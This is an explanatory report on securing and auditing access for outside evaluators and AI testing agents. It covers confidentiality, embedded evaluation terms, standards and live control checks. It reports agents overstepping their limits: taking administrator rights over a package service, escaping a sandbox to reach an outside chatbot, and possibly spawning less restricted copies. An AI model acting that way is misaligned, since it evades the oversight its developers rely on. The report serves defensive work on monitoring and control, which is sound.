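METR evaluates models for several developers, so a careless remark by its staff could reveal one company's unreleased product to another. Its description of its measures to prevent this, accurate as of 17 February 2026, is unusually detailed for an evaluator. METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover model access, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so nobody has to remember it.

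METR's most restricted level covers unreleased models, including their capabilities, the evaluation dates and the developer's identity. Only the researchers working on an evaluation know these details, and only they can generate or read the model's answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which model it means, and they call its developer the playful-panda lab. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing code that only those researchers can open.

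New staff go through background and reference checks, then one-to-one training in which a colleague presses them for information as a journalist or a curious friend might. The policy also warns about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title that might appear on the screen outside a booked room, or a bet on a public prediction market that might reveal what the bettor knows. Even confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to one model can help others narrow down which model it does have.

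METR staff report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel. The organisation logs slips and near-misses, reviews them, and praises people who handle confidential material carefully. This is a sensible way to encourage reporting, because people who expect punishment will keep harmless slips to themselves and the organisation won't learn from them.

The technical measures resemble those that Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside access. Staff sign in with hardware-backed authentication, mostly from approved devices, and a proxy checks authorisation for each request to a model. Software collects logs from most platforms, looks for compromised accounts or unauthorised access to data, and escalates alerts left unresolved after 12 hours. That may be soon enough for an odd login, but it is far too slow for a helpful-only model. OpenAI now expects its own teams to pause a suspicious run within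 about an hour. The ordinary procedures for joiners and leavers handle the vast majority of access changes, with periodic reviews as a backstop.

METR reports that these measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification. A Type I report covers the design of an organisation's controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so a developer choosing an evaluator learns more from it. METR's experience illustrates the difference, because its key for public models was stolen the month after it described these controls. METR (2026) treated the theft as a near-miss and increased its spending on security.

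The confidentiality measures mainly prevent leaks, as METR says. It claims only that they also reduce insider risk by limiting who knows what. A researcher on the playful-panda evaluation could ask the model for help with a real cyberattack while using the right codename, an approved laptop and the correct document labels. She would probably go unnoticed unless someone compared her work with the plan or a colleague read the transcripts.

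The policy also restricts criticism. Staff may point out that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, or compare two models using METR's published results. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". The restriction is reasonable because such a remark would reveal what METR had seen privately, but it means that some of the best-informed people in the field can say little about what they know.

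### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI developer, using its equipment and some of its internal records. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar pledge.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The company says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

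OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The assessors are three evaluation groups (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings. Each has its own agreement and subject.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay them.

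| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records for each assessment; for Transluce, OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Set categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
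| Explaining redactions | METR can disclose that they happened and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affected the conclusions |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's terms give broader access, and Transluce says its own terms are not comparable to "employee-like" access. Many AI safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and seems to him much like contract work.

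OpenAI's terms also contain some protections that other developers could copy. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

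Evaluators can have access to evidence without being free to publish it, as METR's work at Anthropic has shown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which sounds broader than the set categories in its October terms. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

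A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the material doesn't rule out showing it to the committee in private.

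Byrne's distinction is sound, though a private copy can leak too. Charnock and colleagues mention on-site rooms where reviewers read documents under supervision, and Anthropic could offer the committee's members such a room instead of a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), recommends publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A parliamentary committee isn't a regulator, but it also needs evidence from somebody other than the company.

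### Who monitors a critic

A company can easily monitor an embedded evaluator who works on a company laptop. But managers could use the same logs that would expose a theft to see which documents she opened, which employees she met and what her draft report says. If they learn of an awkward finding early, they can prepare a reply or limit her access before she confirms it. If nobody monitors her, however, the company has to trust an outsider with access to its most sensitive systems.

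One solution is to split the monitoring between the developer and the evaluator's employer. The developer's security staff can watch devices, credentials, downloads and departures from the declared plan, but they should not share what they see with the teams under evaluation. The evaluator's employer can judge her conduct and read her working notes. She should write her drafts where the developer's managers can't read them. If she works on the developer's equipment, this probably requires an encrypted folder whose key her employer holds. The developer would still check the report for confidential material before publication.

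The developer must be able to cut off access immediately if it suspects a theft. It should then have to explain why to a neutral party within, say, one working day, and the evaluator should be free to report the interruption and the time lost. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes part of such a procedure. Disputes about access or redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the board of the foundation associated with the company, so someone with no tie to OpenAI would be a more convincing judge.

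The same issue arises before the work begins, when evaluators are chosen. OpenAI reviews and approves Transluce's staff and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Each is a fair ground for refusal, but broad enough that OpenAI could use it to exclude a known critic. This would be harder to hide if OpenAI had to send the neutral party a short written reason for every refusal.

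Employees who talk to evaluators also need protection. If a manager receives a list of everyone who met Apollo's team, some employees won't meet with them. The security team may need to know that a visitor entered a restricted area, but line managers don't need to know who spoke to the visitor there.

### Safe harbours and the case for limits

Researchers without a contract face blunter controls, because a developer can ban them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that companies' terms of service and enforcement deter good-faith safety research, since researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. It proposes that developers commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher follows disclosure rules, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspensions. It also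 proposes that outside bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't reserve protection for researchers it liked.

Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to auditors. They recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which a test harms someone and nobody is liable. The cases at Irregular and AISI make the best-practices condition important, because a safe harbour that covered every well-meant test would leave a company with nobody to claim against if an escaped agent broke into its systems.

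Legal and account protection could depend on a declared testing plan. A tester who stayed within the plan, or promptly reported a departure from it, would keep her account and face no claim from the developer. She would lose that protection if she attacked a system outside the plan. In either case, the developer's promise could not stop third parties from making their own claims. A graduate student testing a chatbot on her own won't have negotiated a plan, but she could file a one-page version with her university before she starts.

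The argument that companies use security to limit scrutiny can hold even if they act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to word its findings mildly. Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's equipment, and an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models needs developers to share them.

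The companies also have legitimate concerns. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. This is a practical concern even with codenames, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

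These reasons justify different limits. A working attack justifies delaying publication of the finding until a fixed date, but not removing it permanently. Training secrets justify redaction, but an outsider should still be able to check whether the redacted passage supports the conclusion. Commercial embarrassment justifies neither delay nor redaction. The company usually decides which of these reasons applies. Apollo's protection against redactions of merely unfavourable findings is valuable, but an unfavourable finding at an AI developer will nearly always rest on confidential evidence. A neutral reader with access to both the redacted and unredacted versions could judge much more credibly than either side whether a redaction protects confidential information or only hides an unfavourable finding.

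Deep access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, emphasised evaluators' expertise and consistent methods. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators with funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, if those companies don't choose who receives it.

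### AI agents as testers

Leila's overnight agent has a credential, a task and many hours without supervision, so the same questions apply to it. Martin and Mercer suggest that their definition of an insider works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo and colleagues, writing about models in US government agencies, call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from that from humans.

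Comparing an agent to an employee overstates their similarity. A firm can put an agent through the same temptation a thousand times before giving it access and can record every action it takes, but it can't do either with an employee. However, fear of prison won't deter an agent, and ten copies of it may share the same fault. The comparison still helps in designing controls. Human insiders typically gain access beyond their role, and OpenAI's agents did the same when they took administrator rights over a package service during a test.

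Each agent, including any started by another agent, should have its own identity, with a separate key and log entry. If Leila's agent starts five helpers to search in parallel, each helper needs its own key. That key should grant no more access than the parent's and should expire when the parent's does. Otherwise an agent could get around its limits by creating a less restricted copy of itself.

The search agent should have only the access its task requires. The register already keeps it away from the helpful-only model. It also doesn't need access to Leila's email, the firm's archive of old jailbreaks or permission to edit its own results. An agent will try many more ways to use its access than a person would in the same time, so the firm should review an agent's permissions even when they would seem harmless in a human's account.

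Every agent also needs a named person who is responsible for it. Leila is responsible for hers during the day, but at night it has to be someone who is awake or whom an alarm will wake, and who can stop the agent without asking permission. The register should name the responsible person for every hour the agent runs. If nobody can take a shift, the agent shouldn't run during it. The responsible person must also understand the declared plan well enough to recognise when the agent departs from it.

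Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially before they receive access, monitoring them continuously while they have it, and adding controls that limit the harm from a model that evades both. They also want organisations to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, with procedures for containing it, revoking its access and reviewing what happened. For a testing agent the list could be short:

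- using a credential that the firm didn't issue to it
- contacting a system outside the plan
- altering a log or a score
- leaving messages or keys for other agents

Software can detect most of these and should stop the agent immediately, because an agent, unlike a human tester, has no reputation to lose if the suspension is a mistake. After a real violation, giving the same agent a new key would not fix the problem. The firm should also pause other agents built on the same model, since they may do the same in the same situation.

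The firm remains responsible for what its agent does, and the contract should state this. It should also specify what happens when the person responsible for the agent resigns. The simplest arrangement is to tie the agent's key to that person's account, so that closing the account stops the agent until someone else agrees to take it over.

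## Checking the arrangement against standards, laws and live tests

An auditor can see in the register for Leila's test that somebody approved her access and set an end date, but not whether the access ended. NIST's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, lists three ways to find out: examine documents, interview people and test the control. Documents and interviews mostly show that a control exists, so the auditor usually has to test it to learn whether it works.

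The documents still matter because they set out what the auditor should test. Four sets of rules are relevant to privileged testers, and they differ greatly in legal force.

### NIST's control catalogue

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must apply to their own systems under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. AI companies have to apply it only if a contract requires them to. CAISI is part of a federal agency, so the catalogue applies to the computers where CAISI stores test results.

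| Control | What it requires | How to check it in Leila's test |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Users and programs get only the access their tasks need | Compare what her account can actually do with the register |
| AC-6(9), logging of privileged functions | The system records each use of a privileged function | Switch a classifier off and on in the test environment, then find both entries |
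| AU-9, protection of audit information | Nobody can read, change or delete logs without authorisation | Try to delete an entry from an ordinary administrator's account |
| PS-7, external personnel | Outside firms follow the organisation's personnel rules and report departures within a set time | Compare the firm's list of leavers with the dates their accounts closed |

The catalogue lets each organisation set many of the numbers itself. PS-7, for instance, requires a deadline for reporting departures, but a developer could choose 30 days and still comply on paper. The auditor should check whether each number is appropriate, not just whether one has been set.

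A second gap is that the catalogue's "privileged functions" may not include prompting a model whose classifiers are already off. The term covers administrative functions, such as creating accounts or changing security settings. Turning off a classifier fits that description, but prompting the model afterward is more dangerous. A developer that adopts AC-6(9) should state in writing that every session with a helpful-only model counts as a privileged function. If a session has a logging exemption, the developer can record its metadata and leave out the text.

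NIST is also writing overlays, which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five for AI, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The agent and developer overlays are the most relevant here, but none of the five is specifically about outsiders who test a model with reduced safeguards. The overlays are voluntary for companies.

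### RAND's security levels

In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which a tester with deep access might pick up in conversation.

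Level 3 is the first to address insiders, adding formal insider-threat programmes, data classification and divided networks. Levels 4 and 5 add vetting to government standards, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company that claims only level 2 has not claimed to have an insider-threat programme. Level 3 looks late to start addressing insiders, because experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. An organisation can also choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how, so an auditor should ask which assets a claimed level covers.

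The scale has no legal force. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it descriptive. It estimates the protection needed against a given attacker and leaves others to decide whether that protection is worth the cost. Its main gap for red teaming is that it covers only theft. A tester who asks a helpful-only model to plan a real attack has stolen neither weights nor know-how, and a company could reach a high level on the scale without making this kind of misuse any harder.

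### The EU code

Developers of the most capable models have obligations under the EU AI Act, whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is one way to demonstrate that they meet them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking those obligations.

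Signatories must state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The minimum measures against insiders include background checks, training in how to recognise and report threats, sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself outside them, and checks for tampering in training data. Signatories must also give evaluators the access the evaluation needs, consider the security risk this creates and protect the evaluation accordingly.

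The background checks apply to employees and contractors who have, or could obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that protect them. Leila can only send queries, so the checks may not apply to her, even in the week when her queries go to a helpful-only model. Under the code, the developer also decides what protection an evaluator's own computers need. A firm with a badly configured sandbox could therefore take part in an evaluation that otherwise follows the code.

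### The rules for testing banks

The EU regulates the testers themselves in one industry, finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select important financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually at least every three years. A red team attacks the firm's live systems as real attackers would. Several of the Act's rules for these tests would suit AI testing.

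External testers need a good reputation, proven expertise, and either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct. They must also supply an independent audit or assurance report on how they manage the risks of testing, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Under a 2025 delegated regulation, the testing firm should have at least five references from earlier work, and its team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each.

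A financial firm can use its own staff for the test only if its supervisor approves and it has dealt with conflicts of interest. Every third test must use outsiders, and the largest banks must use them every time. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets it continue. A leg-up that everyone has agreed and written down avoids the problem AISI had in December, when a setup error gave a model extra access.

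These rules don't apply to AI developers or to the firms that test their models, and they are written for human testers. Leila's overnight agent might run on a model released last month, in which case it couldn't have five years' experience. The nearest equivalent would be a record of its earlier runs, including every time it departed from its declared plan.

AI developers could adopt the insurance rule fairly easily, and it would help with the "liability gap" that worries Brundage and colleagues. The experience rule would be harder to adopt because AI red teaming is so new that a five-year minimum would exclude many of the best people.

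### What three developers promise

A developer's safety framework is the main public statement of its own rules and describes how it will manage catastrophic risks. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since become a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

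The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in force since 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover insiders? | Yes: a plan to log critical development work and check it for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems | Yes: screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity | Indirectly, by recommending RAND levels |
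| Does it cover internal use of reduced-safeguard models? | Only as a recommendation for the whole industry | No specific clause; limited cover of internal use | No specific clause |
| Does it cover evaluators' environments? | No; separate practices for partners do | No specific clause | No specific clause |
| Does it exclude any insiders? | The 2025 security standard that it keeps as a baseline left some out | None named | None named, but the lower RAND levels aren't built to stop insiders |

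Anthropic's policy has the strongest language on insiders, but much of it is a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Under this recommendation, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, even malicious employees with the most access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Companies would have to account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products, and the controls would apply to everyone up to the chief executive. The recommendation describes the risk from a helpful-only model very well.

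Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders. The policy draws such plans partly from a published roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. An auditor should therefore ask how much of the logging is already in place.

The exclusion dates from May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply to its strongest model. The standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", roughly people who had or could get access to systems that process model weights. Version 3.4 promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. That doesn't necessarily mean the protections now stop these insiders, who have the best opportunity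 to steal weights.

OpenAI's framework names no excluded group. It commits the company to screen employees and contractors, monitor for anomalies and run models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. Its wording is weaker where it affects red teamers most. Access to unreleased models is limited and monitored, but the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which would not meet the requirements in NIST's catalogue. The framework also covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", in relation to models that get around oversight, so it does not clearly cover an employee who misuses an internal helpful-only model.

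OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use alongside it, goes further for the most dangerous models. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, its highest level, so they apply even if OpenAI never releases the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the framework for its newer practices as work in progress. Whoever audits OpenAI should record the document and version each promise comes from.

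Google DeepMind recommends RAND level 2 for models with dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. RAND introduces insider-threat programmes at level 3, so a developer following these recommendations would not need one for a model that is dangerous only because it can hack, even though red teamers work with such models with the safeguards off.

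#### Promises and practice

In a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores predate the 2026 versions in the table and are based on what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

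In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised sandboxes with restricted connections. The sandboxes in its cyber tests had no direct internet connection, but on 26 May agents reached the internet through the internal package service. An auditor who had read only the network settings would have concluded that OpenAI had kept its promise.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to release, including sandboxes in research and close monitoring in internal use. It is more current than the framework, but it is the company's own description. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Anthropic says the review will cover procedures, not outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that a required report came out on time without anyone testing whether an expired credential still works.

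The California fines may also discourage companies from making precise promises. A promise to revoke access within five minutes is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" access controls, so a regulator that wants precise promises will have to ask for them.

### What a certificate shows

Certificates are more credible than a company's own description because they come from outside auditors. The usual one is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on an organisation's controls. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a useful example because METR has published it in detail.

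The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed its Type I report on METR's controls on 16 December 2025. Its opinion is that the controls were suitably designed on one day, 1 August 2025, to give reasonable assurance of security if they operated effectively. The report is Type I because it does not assess whether they did. A Type II report would also list the auditor's tests of the controls and the results, including any failures.

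The report's scope matters as much as its type. It covers METR's main evaluation platform, but not developers' sandboxes, non-production accounts or the controls of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from a researcher's server that seems to fall outside this scope, so the theft doesn't contradict the report. Someone who had read only the words "SOC 2" might still have thought such a theft was ruled out.

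METR also describes its controls precisely enough for a developer to compare them with a planned test. It reviews access every quarter, removes leavers' access within three days and keeps security logs for at least a year. These controls are respectable for an office system, but a two-week test could begin and end between quarterly reviews, and three days is a long time for a former employee to keep a credential for a helpful-only model. The contract for such a test should require more frequent access reviews and faster removal, and rely on the certificate only for the ordinary systems around the test.

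OpenAI's framework refers to SOC 2 Type II audits, which are stronger evidence than METR's Type I audit. The framework doesn't specify whether these audits cover the environments where red teamers work. A developer or evaluator that shows an auditor a certificate should expect to be asked which systems and dates it covers, what it leaves out, and what failures the certifying auditor found.

### Testing the controls

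Live checks produce evidence that these documents don't contain. A senior person at the developer and another at the testing firm need to approve the checks in writing, and as few other people as possible should know when they will happen. An embedded evaluator could run them, since she already works inside the company, but nobody on the team being tested should.

#### A planted breach

The simplest way to check monitoring is to break the declared plan harmlessly. Leila's plan covers cybersecurity work on weekdays from her firm's server. The auditor could use a test account with the same permissions to ask for a summary of a biology textbook at three in the morning, or to connect from an address missing from the plan. The content should be innocent because the auditor is testing whether monitoring detects departures from the plan. This also tests for the weakness in the reported Mythos Preview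 case, where unauthorised users avoided notice by asking for simple websites.

Before the breach, the auditor gives one person who can call off the response a sealed note with the time, the account and the exact prompt. Otherwise staff might suspend the real test or accuse Leila of misconduct. That person must also make sure staff still respond to any real alert that arrives at the same time.

Time to detection runs from the first request outside the plan until a person reads the alert. The auditor should repeat the exercise at different hours and with different kinds of breach, because a few successes prove little. Monitoring that catches all of ten planted breaches could still be missing about a quarter of breaches of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for a short run of failed jailbreaks.

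#### A revoked credential

RUSI's controls include automatic expiry, and the check in Leila's register tries each old credential once. An auditor can learn more by trying the credential every minute, starting when someone requests its revocation. Time to revocation runs from that request until every service refuses the credential and all tokens derived from it, and the last job started with it has stopped.

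The auditor should try a valid credential alongside the revoked one. If both fail, the network may be down, and the refusal doesn't show that the revocation worked. The check should also include an unannounced test in which the testing firm tells the developer that an employee has left, using an account created for the exercise. The auditor then measures how long the account stays open. This tests the handover between the two organisations, which checking an automatic expiry date would not.

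#### A drill to stop a run

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

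Somebody detected the problem fairly quickly, and nearly all of the 2 hours 42 minutes between the first query and the end of the run came after that. A company that measured only time to detection would have recorded this case as a success, even though the run continued long after the problem was known.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now connects all of the company's research workloads that generate model output. The system stops output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if it goes down. If it had worked that fast in September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had decided immediately, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes. However, the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, and a person who hesitates can still take two hours.

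A drill should therefore record when each step happens: the event, the alert, the acknowledgement, the decision and the last output. The auditor starts a harmless agent on the same machines as the real tests, has it start a few helper agents, and triggers an alert. The drill ends when all the agents have stopped. At least one drill should be at night, and one should start with the automatic stop disabled so that staff have to find the manual one.

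California's governor signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough, partly because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. A red-team test is easier to shut down because the developer knows where it runs and can keep it in one place.

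#### The share of sessions reviewed

The last measure is how many sessions someone outside the testing team has read. The total number of sessions should come from the developer's metadata, since the tester's archive can miss a thief's sessions. Software should choose which sessions to review at random, because a reviewer may pick short ones to reach a target. It should sample a larger share of sessions with helpful-only models than of sessions with safeguards on.

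The percentage doesn't measure how carefully anyone read. To test that, the auditor can add a few transcripts with harmless planted violations to the sample and count how many of the violations the reviewer reports.

### A scorecard for Leila's test

Suppose an auditor ran live checks throughout Leila's two weeks. The figures below are invented. The developer and the firm agreed on the targets before the test began, so neither could adjust them to fit the results.

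| Measure | Target | Result (invented) | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted breaches detected | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | No |
| Time to detection, slowest of those caught | 15 minutes | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Time to revocation, slowest credential | 5 minutes | 47 minutes | No |
| Stop drill by day, from alert to last output | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Stop drill at night, from alert to last output | 10 minutes | 38 minutes | No |
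| First-week runs reviewed, chosen at random | 5% | 5% (100 of 2,000) | Yes |
| Working accounts missing from the register | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The developer met four of seven targets, but that total is no use as a grade because it counts every miss the same. An unlisted account for the helpful-only model would be far worse than a detection time of 16 minutes. Averages would also mislead. If five credentials stopped working within a minute and the sixth took 47, the average would be under nine minutes, which sounds like a near miss even though a thief could use the sixth credential for the full 47 minutes.

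The slow credential gave Leila access to the helpful-only model and should have expired at 16:00 on the first Friday. The main login stopped working on time, but a refresh token kept renewing her access until 16:47. Her firm needs the same model again on Monday to repeat six tasks. The head of security should not issue the new credential until engineers have fixed the fault and the auditor has watched a test credential stop working. That might delay the repeats by a day.

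The breach at two in the morning was missed because it used the search agent's key. The alert rule covered only people's accounts, and nobody had added the agent's. In the night drill, the person on call saw the alert within three minutes but had no permission to stop the run, and spent the next half hour looking for someone who did. Both faults affect the agent's overnight work, so it should stay off at night until the auditor has repeated both checks. If the repairs take two days, Leila loses two nights of searching and may need to ask for an extension.
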